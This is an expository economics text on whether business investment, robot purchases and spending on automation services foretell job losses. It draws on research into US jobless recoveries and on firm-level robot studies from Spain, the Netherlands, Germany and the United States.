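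Tax rules can move spending from one year to another. Under bonus depreciation, a US company deducts a large share of the cost of equipment in the year it starts using it. That share fell from 60 percent in 2024 to 40 percent at the start of 2025, so a company planning to buy servers in January had a reason to buy them in December. That would raise investment in one quarter and lower it in the next without any change in automation. A tax law signed on 4 July 2025 permanently restored the full deduction for equipment acquired after 19 January. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, buying $1 million of servers now cuts the first year's tax bill by $210,000, compared with about $109,000 under the 40 percent rule. Neither BEA nor company reports date investment by the tax deduction, so the law affects the figures only if firms change their purchases. Some probably will, because the deduction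 makes equipment cheaper relative to workers.

The tax rules for software changed too. From 2022 to 2024, companies had to spread the cost of domestic software development over five years and could deduct only a tenth of it in the first, but they could deduct a subscription immediately. Spending $1 million on programmers' pay therefore cost a profitable company $189,000 more in first-year tax than spending it on a subscription. The 2025 law restored the immediate deduction for software written in the United States, though companies still have to spread the cost of development abroad over 15 years. The tax change could partly explain any shift from subscriptions to in-house software after 2024, or any recovery in programmer hiring.

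Accounting rules determine how much in-house software appears as capex in a company's reports. Under US rules, companies have generally treated planning and training as operating expenses and capitalized coding and testing, which leaves managers some discretion over where one stage ends and the next begins. Companies can also capitalize some of the cost of setting up a cloud service, but they report those payments with operating cash flows, so the payments do not appear in capex. In September 2025 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets the rules, dropped the stages. Companies will instead start capitalizing once managers have committed the money and the project will probably be completed and used as intended. The new test becomes mandatory for fiscal years beginning after 15 December 2027, and companies may adopt it earlier. A jump or drop in a company's software capex when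 it adopts the test could come from the accounting change rather than from automation.

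## Did investment data give warning of the jobless recoveries?

Much spending on automation barely shows up in the accounts, but the computer boom of the late 1990s was big enough to be clear in US investment figures. After the recessions of 1990-91, 2001 and 2007-09, output grew again while employment kept falling, a pattern called a jobless recovery. Some economists blame technology. If they are right, and investment gives early warning of automation, it should have done so in these years.

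### Three recoveries without jobs

Jobs used to come back quickly after a recession. *The "Jobless Recovery" From the 2001 Recession* (Labonte and Levine, 2004), a report for the US Congress, compares the ten recessions from 1948 to 2001. After the first eight, private employment fell for at most three more months and passed its old peak within 15 months. After the 1990-91 recession, it fell for another 11 months and didn't pass its old peak until May 1993.

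In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2012, revised 2018), Jaimovich and Siu measured all three recoveries by dividing the number of people with jobs by the adult population and counting months from the official end of each recession.

| | 1990-91 | 2001 | 2007-09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | July 1990 to March 1991 | March to November 2001 | December 2007 to June 2009 |
| Months until output regained half its loss | 9 | 3 | 15 |
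| Months until employment stopped falling | 17 | 23 | 23 |
| Months until employment regained its level at the end of the recession | 31 | 55 | 76 |

After the recessions that ended in 1970, 1975 and 1982, employment by this measure stopped falling after four months on average and regained its level after ten. Output recovered about as fast in the early recessions as in the recent ones.

The measure can keep falling while the number of jobs rises, if the population grows faster. The BLS payroll count reached its low in February 2010, eight months after the 2007-09 recession ended. It was then about 8.7 million jobs below its January 2008 level. By this count, that recovery looks less jobless, though the loss was far larger than in the other two.

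The recovery after 2001 is the most useful test, because it followed a boom in technology spending. Private employment fell from 111.6 million jobs in March 2001 to 109.5 million in November, when the recession ended. It fell by another 1.3 million, to 108.2 million, by August 2003, although output had passed its old peak by early 2002. Manufacturers cut 1.4 million jobs during the recovery, and private services added only 164,000.

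The unemployment rate showed only part of this. It stayed between 5.6 and 6.0 percent for more than a year, partly because people had stopped looking for work and no longer counted as unemployed. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates US recessions, did not announce until July 2003 that this one had ended in November 2001, because its committee had hesitated over the employment figures.

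### What an observer could have inferred in early 2001

The high-tech share of business spending on equipment and software rose from about 35 percent in the mid-1990s to almost 45 percent at the end of 2000, according to *A retrospective on business-cycle recoveries*, a speech Ferguson (2004) gave as vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve. He blamed the rise on unreasonable expectations about the profits the Internet would bring.

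The spending then collapsed. Business investment fell sharply during the 2001 recession and kept shrinking, at a rate of 0.75 percent, in the first year and a half of recovery. It had grown at an average annual rate of 7.5 percent over the same interval after the six recessions that ended between 1958 and 1982. By mid-2004 both investment and employment were growing again.

An observer who treated rising business investment, especially in technology, as a warning of job losses would have been wrong in all three phases.

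| Period | Business investment | Jobs | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s to 2000 | Rising, most of all in high-tech | Unemployment fell to 3.9 percent | Warning, no losses |
| March 2001 to August 2003 | Falling, then weak | Private employers cut 3.4 million jobs | No warning, heavy losses |
| First half of 2004 | Rising | Private employers added about 200,000 a month | Warning, no losses |

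Investment and employment rose and fell together, as they do when both follow sales. Asking whether companies had bought more equipment than they could use would have been more useful than looking for automation. Excess equipment pointed to a fall in orders and to layoffs at the firms that made it. Between November 2001 and August 2003, makers of computers and electronics cut nearly 250,000 jobs, telecommunications providers about 150,000 and computer design firms about 100,000. These people lost work because customers stopped buying technology, rather than because technology replaced them.

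Manufacturers started cutting jobs in July 2000, while high-tech spending was still near its peak and eight months before the recession began. Industry payrolls would therefore have given a warning sooner than investment did.

### Could the boom have cost jobs later?

Investment might have given warning only to an observer willing to wait several years. Firms need time to reorganize around new technology, so spending in 1998 might remove jobs only in 2002. Productivity figures offer some support for this. Output per hour rose by more than 2 percent during the 2001 recession, whereas in most earlier postwar recessions it had been flat or fallen. It then rose by about 5 percent a year over the next two years. Ferguson attributed part of the gain to companies making better use of high-tech equipment they had already installed.

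No fixed delay between investment and job losses fits the dates. High-tech spending began rising in the mid-1990s and reached its highest share at the end of 2000. A one-year delay would mean job losses starting around 1997, when the labor market was strong. A five-year delay would get the start about right but put the heaviest losses around 2005. By then, private employment had been growing since September 2003, and Jaimovich and Siu found that the jobs most open to automation had stopped declining. The 1991 recovery doesn't fit either, because it was jobless before the high-tech boom began.

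A variable delay between investment and job losses fits better. Firms may buy equipment in good years but reorganize around it only when sales fall, because disrupting production then loses them less revenue. The recession would then determine when jobs were lost, so investment figures alone could not predict the timing.

Andolfatto and MacDonald's *Jobless Recoveries* (2004) models a different kind of delay. Only a quarter of firms can ever use a new technology, which raises their productivity by about 60 percent. At first only 1 percent of those firms know how to use it. The rest take workers off production to learn, and learning gets easier as more firms succeed. Wages rise at the firms that can use the technology, so workers elsewhere quit to look for jobs there, and each year half of those searching fail to find one.

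In Andolfatto and MacDonald's model, output dips at first because people are learning or searching for work instead of producing. When enough firms have mastered the technology, productivity jumps and output grows, but the number of people searching also grows, which makes the recovery jobless. Unemployment peaks nine years after the technology arrives. The extended jobless recovery disappeared when Andolfatto and MacDonald let workers change jobs without delay, let all the eligible firms learn at once, or made the technology useful to nearly everyone.

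The model uses numbers chosen to illustrate a mechanism, which was not tested against data on technology use. Its timing matches the late 1990s poorly. If the technology was the Internet and it arrived around 1995, output growth in the model would turn positive only in 1999 or 2000, but the actual economy boomed throughout those years. Still, the model is relevant to early warning because a jobless recovery can follow in it without a rise in recorded investment. Each firm's capital stays the same size, and firms pay for the new technology entirely through the wages of the people who learn it.

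### Weak demand, shifting industries and imports

Labonte and Levine thought weak spending was the most compelling explanation. Output grew at an annual rate of 2.6 percent in the first seven quarters after the 2001 recession, compared with 5 percent or more after most postwar recessions. They listed shocks that could have held spending back, including the stock market crash, the September 11 attacks, accounting scandals and the approach of war in Iraq. Core inflation fell from 2.6 percent in 2001 to 1.4 percent in 2003, which also points to weak demand.

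Productivity could still be part of this explanation. To keep unemployment steady, output has to grow about as fast as productivity and the labor force combined. From the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, productivity grew 1.5 percent a year and the labor force 1 percent, so output growth of 2.5 percent was enough. If productivity growth rises to 2.5 percent, output has to grow by 3.5 percent. The 2.6 percent growth recorded after 2001 would have been enough at the earlier rate of productivity growth but was too slow at the higher one.

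Labonte and Levine argued that it is still a mistake to blame productivity, because the extra income goes to workers or investors, who can spend it. If they don't, the problem is too little spending. Andolfatto and MacDonald objected that this assumes a shortage of demand without explaining it. The shortage could arise because firms are slow to cut prices as their costs fall, but prices would have to stay stuck for several quarters, longer than they thought the data allow.

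Demand also can't easily explain the contrast with 1970. By Labonte and Levine's figures, output grew by only 2.5 percent a year after that recession, about as slowly as in 2001-03, yet private employment did much better, with no decline at all after the recession ended. The comparison is rough because their growth window starts before the recession's official end.

In *Has Structural Change Contributed to a Jobless Recovery?* (2003), Groshen and Potter proposed that jobs were moving permanently between industries. A firm can recall workers from a temporary layoff in days, but a firm in a growing industry has to create a position and search for someone to fill it. They classed the change in each of 70 industries as structural, meaning permanent, if employment moved in the same direction during the recession and the recovery, and as cyclical if it reversed. Structural industries held 79 percent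 of employment in 2001, compared with 57 percent in the early 1990s and about half in the two earlier downturns they examined.

Labonte and Levine pointed out that this method almost guarantees the result. If all industries lost 2 percent of their jobs in a recession and another 1 percent in the following year, the method would class all of them as structural, even though no jobs had moved between industries. Whenever total employment keeps falling after a recession, whatever the reason, most industries will appear to be in permanent decline. The Chicago Fed's *Can Sectoral Labor Reallocation Explain the Jobless Recovery?* (2003) used a more common definition and concluded that shifts across broad industries did not adequately explain it. Labonte and Levine report that, in the paper's figures, structural change increased less in the 2001 recession than in any other recession of the previous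 four decades.

Groshen and Potter's evidence on layoffs holds up better. In the four recessions before 1990, temporary layoffs rose and then fell sharply, which sped up the recovery in jobs. They barely rose in 1990-91 and mattered even less in 2001. Technology may have had little to do with this change, because union contracts often required temporary layoffs and union coverage fell from 34 percent of private nonfarm workers in 1956 to 9.4 percent in 2002. Layoffs and hires both declined slightly in 2002, so the shortfall in jobs seems to have come more from weak hiring than from a rise in layoffs.

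They also looked for signs of overinvestment. Of the 18 industries whose employment grew fastest in the 1990s, seven lost jobs in both the recession and the recovery. An observer in early 2001 who expected all 18 to shrink for good would have been wrong about the other eleven.

Imports and offshoring could also have cost jobs after 2001. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, a month after the recession ended, and manufacturing lost slightly more jobs during the recovery than the private sector lost on net. When a factory moves abroad, its investment and employment in the United States end together, which matches the pattern in the data. Replacing workers with machines should instead show up as spending on equipment.

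Manufacturing cannot fully explain the jobless recoveries, however. Jaimovich and Siu recalculated each recovery as if manufacturing employment had rebounded as it did before the 1990s. After the 1991 recession, total employment would have returned to its end-of-recession level in 23 months instead of 31. Two years after the 2001 and 2009 recessions ended, it would still have been below that level. This limits how much import competition in goods can explain, but it is less informative about the offshoring of office work.

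### Routine jobs disappear in recessions

Jaimovich and Siu sorted workers by occupation instead of industry. They classed an occupation as routine if it consisted mostly of tasks that follow explicit rules, and put office, sales, production, transport, construction and repair jobs in this group. Its share of employment fell from 56 percent in 1982 to 42 percent in 2017. They classed managers, professionals, technicians and service workers, such as janitors and home care aides, as non-routine.

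Routine employment fell by about a quarter relative to the adult population from 1990 to 2017. The decline came in steps, and 88 percent of it occurred during the three recessions or within six months before or after them. Those periods cover only about a fifth of the years from 1990 to 2017. Routine jobs had also borne most of the losses in earlier recessions, but they had recovered afterward. After 1990 they did not, while non-routine employment mostly kept growing or soon recovered.

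Jaimovich and Siu calculated how total employment would have changed after the recessions that ended in 1991, 2001 and 2009 if routine jobs had rebounded as they did on average after those that ended in 1970, 1975 and 1982. They scaled the rebound to the size of each recent fall and left non-routine employment at its actual level. In this calculation, total employment started rising five months after the 1991 and 2001 recessions and seven months after the 2009 recession. It returned to its level at the recession's end within 10, 10 and 18 months, compared with the actual 31, 55 and 76. When they instead applied the earlier pattern to non-routine jobs, total employment did not clearly recover after any of the three recessions.

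State figures show a similar pattern for 2007-09. Among the 35 states that had a recession in that period, the median state lost more jobs over the next two years, equal to a quarter of its recession losses. If its routine jobs had rebounded as they did after 1982, it would have regained 128 percent of the jobs it lost in the recession.

This accounting result shows where the missing jobs were, but not why they were missing. Jaimovich and Siu had no data on what firms bought. They relied on earlier research linking the decline of routine work mainly to technology, but a bookkeeping job that moved to India would look the same in their figures as one lost to technology. Job losses in the 2007-09 recession were also more widespread, and non-routine employment kept shrinking for 16 months after the recession ended.

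Their result suggests that occupation data are more useful than investment data for forecasting job losses. Someone who knew in 2007 which jobs were routine and how the previous two recessions had gone could have predicted, without any investment data, which jobs would disappear in the next recession and not return. But they could not have predicted when the losses would start until the recession began.

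### The same technology in other countries

Computers and robots spread throughout the rich world, so if they caused jobless recoveries, other rich countries should have had such recoveries too. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, tested this with 71 recessions in 17 developed countries between 1970 and 2011. They compared recessions before and after 1985, measuring growth in hours worked during each recession and the two years after it, for whole countries and for 28 industries in each.

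Output recovered more slowly in the later period, but the recovery in hours worked was not significantly slower. Industries with more routine work did no worse in recent recoveries than in earlier ones, and neither did industries where robots could do a larger share of the work. When Graetz and Michaels looked at the United States alone, they found, as Jaimovich and Siu had, that recoveries were slower in recent decades, especially in routine-heavy industries.

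In one test that bears on investment, they ranked industries by the share of information and communication technology in their capital in 1995, before most of the boom. Across all the countries, the technology-heavy industries had somewhat weaker employment growth in the first year of recent recoveries but not in the second. The evidence for slower employment growth in these industries was stronger in the United States, though only some of the estimates were statistically significant. The kind of capital an industry used in 1995 might therefore have helped a little to predict employment growth in its next recovery, at least in the United States.

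Jaimovich and Siu ran their own international test and got a different answer from Graetz and Michaels. In 14 European countries before 1990, employment in the year after a recession grew on average by 1.44 times the number of jobs lost in the recession. After 1990, it fell by a further 0.73 times the loss. Output showed no such change. Because their measure divides by the size of the loss, a recession with few job losses can produce a very large ratio, and the ratios varied widely between recessions. Graetz and Michaels used annual growth in hours, split the data at a different year and covered more countries. Jaimovich and Siu accept that the link between routine jobs and jobless recoveries outside the United States needs more study.

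Something specific to the United States may have determined how technology affected recoveries. According to IZA, the research institute that published their working paper, Graetz and Michaels suggest two possible explanations. American firms may have adopted technology differently, or American policy and institutions may have mattered. For example, longer unemployment benefits can slow a return to work, and weaker unions make it easier to replace workers. In either case, the same spending on computers could precede a jobless recovery in one country and an ordinary one in another.

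### Job postings and investment after 2007

Job postings offer a closer view of what firms did during a recession. In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, Hershbein and Kahn (2018) compared US metropolitan areas using online postings from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015. They estimated how hard the 2007-09 recession hit each area from its mix of industries and how those industries fared nationally, so that local companies' hiring decisions would not drive the measure. They then compared how much employers in each area had raised their education, experience and skill requirements since 2007.

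Skill requirements rose more in the areas that the recession hit harder, and the difference lasted at least until the end of 2015. An employer that wanted a clerk with a high school diploma in 2007 might have asked for a degree and computer skills in 2010. Part of the reason could be that employers can be choosy when many people are looking for work, but that explains the rise in 2010 better than it explains why the rise lasted after unemployment fell.

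Investment data support the idea that firms were also changing how they worked. Metropolitan areas and firms with larger increases in skill requirements also had greater capital investment. The increase in requirements was largest in routine office occupations, where wages also grew relative to other jobs. Hershbein and Kahn concluded that the recession had sped up a shift toward technologies that do routine tasks, and toward the more skilled workers who use them.

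This is the best evidence from the three recoveries that labor-substituting investment and a change in hiring go together, but it doesn't show that the investment came first. Both changed over roughly the same years, and the postings data skip 2008 and 2009, when a lead of a few months would have been visible. The local downturn clearly came before both. An outsider might also have noticed the change in postings first, because postings are public as soon as an employer advertises, while a company's capital spending appears only in its next accounts.

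## What happens to jobs after firms buy robots?

Total technology spending was a poor guide to job losses around 2001, partly because it covered so many kinds of equipment. Industrial robots are a narrower category: programmable machines that weld, paint, assemble or pack without an operator, so most of them do work that people used to do. If any kind of equipment spending predicts job losses, spending on robots should. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counts how many robots each industry uses.

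In the United States, regions whose industries installed more robots lost jobs compared with other regions. But firms that buy robots usually end up with more workers than similar firms that don't.

### Regions with more robots

No official source counts the robots in each American town, so Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, estimated them from the local mix of industries. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most residents also work, and calculated each zone's exposure to robots:

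$$\text{Exposure}_c = \sum_i \ell_{ci}\,R_i$$

Here $\ell_{ci}$ is industry $i$'s share of employment in zone $c$. $R_i$ is the number of robots the industry added per thousand workers, minus the number it would have added if its robots had grown only as fast as its output. Suppose $R_i$ is 10 for carmakers and zero for every other industry. A zone with 20 percent of its jobs in car plants would have an exposure of 2 robots per thousand workers, and one with 2 percent would have an exposure of 0.2.

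Comparing American robot purchases with employment does not by itself show that robots changed employment. Carmakers might buy robots because a union has won higher wages, or stop buying them because of a local recession, and either event could change employment on its own. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used an instrument, a variable that predicts American adoption but that local American conditions do not affect. They combined the number of robots that the same industries added in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden with each zone's mix of industries in 1970.

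One more robot per thousand workers, roughly the national increase from 1993 to 2007, lowered a zone's ratio of private employment to population by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77 percent. The drop in employment comes to about six jobs per robot. From 1970 to 1990, before robots spread, employment and wages in the more exposed zones had followed about the same path as elsewhere.

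The national loss is smaller than the local loss, because people in other zones benefit from cheaper goods and share in the profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate it at 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 jobs in all. That estimate depends on a model of trade between zones, and they advise more caution with it than with the local estimate.

Most of the local job losses were outside the factories. In a version of the estimate that uses the European robot figures directly, employment fell by 0.45 points, of which manufacturing accounted for only 0.16. The rest came from businesses such as builders, shops and personal services, whose customers had less to spend. Knowing which factories were buying robots would therefore not have shown where most of the jobs were lost.

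Another shock to car towns could look like an effect of robots, because the car industry's share of local employment explains 67 percent of the variation in exposure to robots between zones. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effects of car-industry robots and all other robots separately and found them similar.

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied nearly the same method to 402 German regions from 1994 to 2014. The average region's exposure rose by 4.6 robots per thousand workers, several times the American increase. For each robot, manufacturing lost 1.7 jobs and the rest of the economy gained 2. Nearly all the gains were in business services such as computing, cleaning and security, which factories often buy from other companies.

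The estimated net gain of 0.3 jobs per robot is imprecise. The larger of the study's two standard errors is about 2.2 jobs, so the true figure could plausibly be anything from a loss of about four jobs to a gain of about four and a half. That range still excludes the American estimate of six local jobs lost per robot.

A 2018 study by Graetz and Michaels compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. According to *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020), the study found that robots accounted for 15 percent of productivity growth and had virtually no effect on total employment. It did find that low-skill workers lost jobs. So even a perfect count of new robots would not have been enough to forecast a country's total employment. A forecaster who applied the American estimate to Germany would have predicted heavy losses that did not happen.

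### Firms that buy robots

Regional studies assume that every firm in an industry is equally likely to use robots. Koch and colleagues had data on individual firms from an annual survey in which about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers report whether they use robots. Firms that started using robots between 1990 and 1998 increased their workforce by more than 50 percent from 1998 to 2016, while firms that never used them cut theirs by more than 20 percent.

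This comparison exaggerates the effect of robots, because the buyers were already larger and more productive. To correct for that, Koch and colleagues gave more weight to the non-buyers that most resembled future buyers, then compared how the two groups changed. Output at the buyers rose by 20 to 25 percent within four years, and employment rose by about 10 percent. Their labor costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points as a share of the value of their output. As in the earlier example with a demand elasticity of 2, employment rose while labor's share fell.

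*Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) found a similar pattern in the Netherlands. It identified buyers from international trade records, where robots have their own product code, and counted a firm as a buyer once its total robot imports since 2009 passed about €2,500. That threshold is low and excludes installation costs, yet only 218 of 46,914 firms passed it. *Robots and Work* (Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun, 2025) compared American manufacturing plants that adopted robots with plants in the same industry and local labor market that did not.

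| Study | Firms | Effect on buyers | Effect on firms that did not buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues | Spain, 1990-2016 | Jobs up 10% | Jobs down 10% where robot users make half the industry's sales |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Netherlands, 2009-2020 | Hours up 4.3% | Hours down 6% for each standard deviation of adoption by competitors |
| Adrianto and colleagues | United States, 2010-2022 | Jobs up 15% | Jobs down |

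All three studies found that firms without robots lost work. Koch and colleagues report that Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo also found that firms with robots in France grew at their competitors' expense. Robots lower a firm's costs, so the firm can cut prices and win orders from competitors. In Spain, firms without robots were also more likely to close as robots spread through their industry.

### When the buyer grows and the industry shrinks

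A hypothetical industry has four firms that make the same metal part, and each employs 100 people. One buys robots, cuts its price and wins orders from the other three. It needs fewer people per part but makes so many more parts that it hires ten people. The other three each cut five jobs.

| | Jobs before | Jobs after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that bought robots | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Three competitors | 300 | 285 | −15 |
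| Industry | 400 | 395 | −5 |

Anyone watching only the buyer would see investment followed by hiring and conclude that robots create jobs. The three competitors bought no robots, so their investment gave no sign that they were about to shrink. Comparing the buyer with its competitors makes the mistake worse. The buyer grew by 10 percent and they shrank by 5 percent, so the robots appear to have raised employment by about 15 percent, but that figure counts the competitors' job losses as part of the gain.

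This could affect the American estimate, because Adrianto and colleagues matched buyers with plants in the same industry and local labor market. Those plants are among the most likely to lose orders to the buyers, so some of the 15 percent may be jobs that the comparison plants lost.

The Spanish result could also mean either that employment at robot buyers grew or only that it fell less than at other firms. Suppose an industry has 1,000 jobs, half of them at firms that buy robots, and the other firms lose 10 percent of theirs. If the buyers' employment rises 10 percent from its starting level, the industry gains 50 jobs and loses 50. If it only ends up 10 percent higher than the other firms' employment, the buyers have 495 jobs and the others have 450, so the industry has lost 55. Koch and colleagues estimated the effect on buyers relative to non-buyers, so the second reading is more likely.

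In the Netherlands, firms that bought robots at some point employed 6.8 percent of the workers in the sample, so a 4.3 percent increase in their hours adds only about 0.3 percent to total hours. A fall of slightly more than 0.3 percent in the other firms' hours would cancel that gain. By the Dutch estimate, an increase of only a twentieth of a standard deviation in robot adoption by competitors would cause such a fall.

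It is also doubtful that robots caused the job gains at firms that bought them, because firms may invest in response to higher sales. If a firm buys robots and hires people to fill a large contract, a statistical comparison can wrongly attribute the hiring to the robots. Matching firms on their past size and productivity does not solve this problem if the contract arrives after the period used for matching. A firm that bought robots only because they had become cheaper might cut jobs instead.

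*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on Employment and Wages*, a study of Korean manufacturers with at least 50 employees, compares firms with the same sales, which removes most of the scale effect and leaves something closer to the displacement effect. From 2017 to 2022, firms working with robots had 2 to 3 percent fewer employees than other firms with the same sales, while firms working with AI had slightly more. The robot result is uncertain because the difference could easily be zero in one of the three versions of the estimate, and because the survey did not separate firms that used robots from firms that developed them.

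### Who loses work inside the firm

A firm's existing workers can also suffer losses while its payroll grows. Acemoglu and colleagues linked the Dutch firms to tax records to follow individual workers. After a firm bought robots, the hourly wages of its blue-collar workers in routine jobs fell about 2.3 percent behind those of their colleagues. Existing staff worked fewer hours even though the firm's total hours rose, which implies that new hires did the additional work.

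In Denmark, Humlum found that firms with robots replaced production workers with engineers, researchers and technicians. According to Koch and colleagues, he attributed a quarter of the fall in production workers' share of employment since 1990 to robots. They found no such shift in Spain, where employment did not fall for any group of workers, including the low-skilled, at firms that bought robots. The Danish change would have shown up in occupation data but not in total headcount.

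### Could investment totals have shown the losses?

American industry added about 120,000 robots between 1993 and 2007. Acemoglu and Restrepo give typical prices of $44,000 to $88,000 each, depending on the industry, so the machines cost between $5 billion and $11 billion. Installation, programming and maintenance make up two-thirds to three-quarters of the full cost, which brings the total to between $16 billion and $42 billion, or $1 billion to $3 billion a year. Replacing worn-out robots would add to this.

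American companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on equipment during that period, so robots probably made up about 1 percent of the total or less. A doubling of robot purchases would have been hard to distinguish from an ordinary quarterly change in spending on trucks or computers. Monthly payroll figures would not have shown the job losses either, because 400,000 jobs spread evenly over 14 years is about 2,400 a month, a fiftieth of the payroll survey's current margin of error.

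Breaking investment down by industry would have helped little in spotting automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo found a correlation of −0.37 between robot adoption and growth in total capital across all 19 industries, so industries whose capital grew faster tended to adopt fewer robots. Within manufacturing the correlation was positive, but at 0.22 it was too weak to be of much use.

General equipment also seems to affect jobs differently from robots. When Acemoglu and Restrepo added exposure to growth in total capital to their estimates, robots still reduced employment, while total capital and information technology were, if anything, associated with job gains. They explain the difference with a model in which some capital takes over tasks and some makes workers more productive at the tasks they already do. A new press that lets a worker stamp more parts can raise demand for that worker, but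 a robot that loads the press can remove the job.

Acemoglu and colleagues describe two studies from other countries that also found no job losses from broader equipment investment. One found that it raised employment in France, even for unskilled production workers, and the other found that advanced equipment did not harm low-skilled workers in Finland. Both studies group machines that automate work with machines that do not, so their results could hide job losses from automation.

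Bonus depreciation, a tax break, lowers the after-tax cost of trucks and machine tools as well as robots. If companies respond by buying more of everything, equipment investment will rise sharply even if the share that replaces workers stays the same. Treating that rise as a warning of job losses could easily produce a false alarm.

### How early a robot count could have helped

Counting robots directly would have avoided most of these problems, but an observer at the time could not have done it for each American industry. The federation published a total for the United States from 1993 but did not break it down by industry until 2004. European figures could have filled the gap, as they later did for Acemoglu and Restrepo. The observer would still have needed an estimate of how many jobs are lost per robot, and Acemoglu and Restrepo did not publish theirs until 2020.

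The studies also give little idea of how far ahead robot purchases would have warned of job losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo measured changes between 1990, 2000 and 2007, so their results show that robots and job losses went together over a decade but not which came first within it. When they extended the period to 2014, the effect of a robot on employment was about 40 percent smaller and its effect on wages about 40 percent larger. They suggest that some jobs may have returned as wages kept falling. A forecast based on the earlier estimate would have overstated the job losses and understated the fall in wages.

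The annual Dutch wage data suggest that robot purchases give a short warning at best. Hourly wages at firms that bought robots showed no unusual change up to two years before the purchase, and most of the change came in the year before it. Acemoglu and colleagues think firms and workers were probably anticipating the robots. If hiring responded in the same way, import records would have shown the purchase only after the firm had started to adjust. Orders placed with manufacturers might have given more notice, but the study has no data on them.

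In Germany, the job losses would have been hard to detect even with good robot data, because most of the fall in factory employment came from jobs that plants never created. This mainly affected young people starting work, more of whom went into services or to university instead. Workers already employed in manufacturing became more likely to stay at their original plant when exposure to robots rose, and many moved to better-paid jobs there, though those who had to leave lost earnings. Nearly all of the fall in employment would not have appeared in layoff figures, but a count of young people starting factory jobs would have shown it as it happened.

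## Does spending on software and automation services foretell job losses?

Offices, shops and call centers automate by paying an outside specialist to install a system, buying software or having their own programmers write it, and they seldom buy robots. Studies from the Netherlands, South Korea, France and the United States have compared this spending with what happened to workers afterward. Whether the spending foretells job losses depends heavily on what the firm paid for.

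### Firms that pay specialists to automate

Dutch firms record payments to outside companies for automation services as a separate item in their profit and loss accounts. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistical office, asks for the amount in a mandatory yearly survey of all private non-financial firms with more than 50 employees and a sample of smaller ones. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) matched the answers to official records of individual workers to follow the people who were already at a firm when it automated.

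The item covers self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service, among other things. A company that paid a consultant to set up an AI support desk would presumably report the fee there. These payments are operating expenses, so they don't appear in capex. A draft of the study, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020), covers 35,567 firms with about 5 million workers a year from 2000 to 2016. The average firm spent the equivalent of 0.44 percent of its other costs on automation services, or about €1,000 per worker a year. Firms reported no spending in nearly a third of their yearly answers.

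The survey does not record which technology a firm bought, but it covers industries that import records miss. Automation services made up about 1 percent of costs at professional and technical firms, roughly a hundred times what these firms spent on imported robots and other automatic machinery.

Spending on these services comes in bursts, jumping for a single year and then dropping back. Bessen and colleagues call a year an automation spike if the firm's automation costs, as a share of its other costs, are at least three times their average in all its other years. A firm that usually spends 1 percent has a spike when it spends 3 percent or more. Over the 17 years, 10,422 firms, or 29 percent, had at least one spike, and most of those had only one. In a typical year, about 5 percent of firms had one. An observer could not have identified spikes exactly as they happened, because the average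 includes later years.

Employment at firms with a spike in automation spending grew about 2 percentage points a year faster than at firms without one, and the gap was about the same in manufacturing as in other industries. As with robots, this gap does not show that automation creates jobs, because growing firms may be more likely to automate.

Bessen and colleagues compared firms that automated with firms that automated later, because these are more alike than firms that automate and firms that never do. If a firm's spending on automation spiked in 2005, they compared its workers with workers at firms whose spike came in 2010 or later. The study followed people who had been with their employer for at least three years, most of whom would have had permanent contracts. It matched them with people in the same sector who had earned about the same in each of the three years before the spike.

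The average long-serving worker lost about 1 percent of annual pay in the year of the spike, and the loss grew by about half a percentage point a year, to 3 percent in the fifth year. The five-year total was 10 percent of one year's pay, or about €4,000, in the draft and 9 percent in the published version.

Nearly all of the lost pay came from time out of work. People who kept or found a job earned about the same per day as before, but the average worker spent about 13 more days without a job over the five years. Of every 1,000 long-serving workers still at the firm at the start of the fifth year, about 125 left that year, compared with 88 at the firms that automated later. Unemployment benefits and other payments replaced only about 15 percent of the lost pay. Losses were larger at small firms and for older and middle-educated workers.

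Workers who had joined the firm less than three years before the spending spike lost nothing on average. They may have adapted more easily, or the firm may have hired some of them because it was about to automate, in which case hiring would have changed before spending did.

Automation may not have caused all of the departures that followed a spending spike. When Bessen and colleagues left out firms that seemed to have changed managers shortly before the spike, the losses were somewhat smaller. A new manager might install a new system and also cut staff for other reasons. This matters less to a forecaster, who only needs the spending to come before the losses.

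### How quickly the losses build

The gradual increase in departures helps early warning because most of them come well after the spending. Bessen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the delay. Permanent contracts make dismissal expensive, the firm may pay for a system before it works properly, and it takes time to find out who fits the new way of working. In *Automatic Reaction*, another version of the study, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2023) add that automation displaced far fewer workers than mass layoffs do.

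But small, gradual losses are also hard to see. A firm with 1,000 long-serving workers that loses 125 in a year instead of 88 will not attract attention, and its total employment may still be rising. In a sample limited to firms with a spike, Bessen and colleagues found that employment growth slowed afterward and in some cases turned negative. *Firm-Level Automation*, a companion paper by Bessen, Goos and colleagues, describes the slowdown as marked in both manufacturing and other industries. For example, a firm that grew by 4 percent a year before the spike might grow by 1 percent a year after it, and its payroll records would show slower growth but no cuts.

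*Post-Automation Workforce Dynamics in (Non-)Multinationals* (Roesch, 2024), a later study of the same survey, suggests that the effect differs a good deal between multinationals and domestic firms. It followed about 22,000 Dutch firms from 2010 to 2021, counting those with foreign owners or foreign affiliates as multinationals. About a third of the comparison workers at multinationals left within four years without any automation. Automation raised departures by a further 24 percentage points at multinationals and by about 11 points at domestic firms. At multinationals, about 10 of the 24 points came in the year of the spike.

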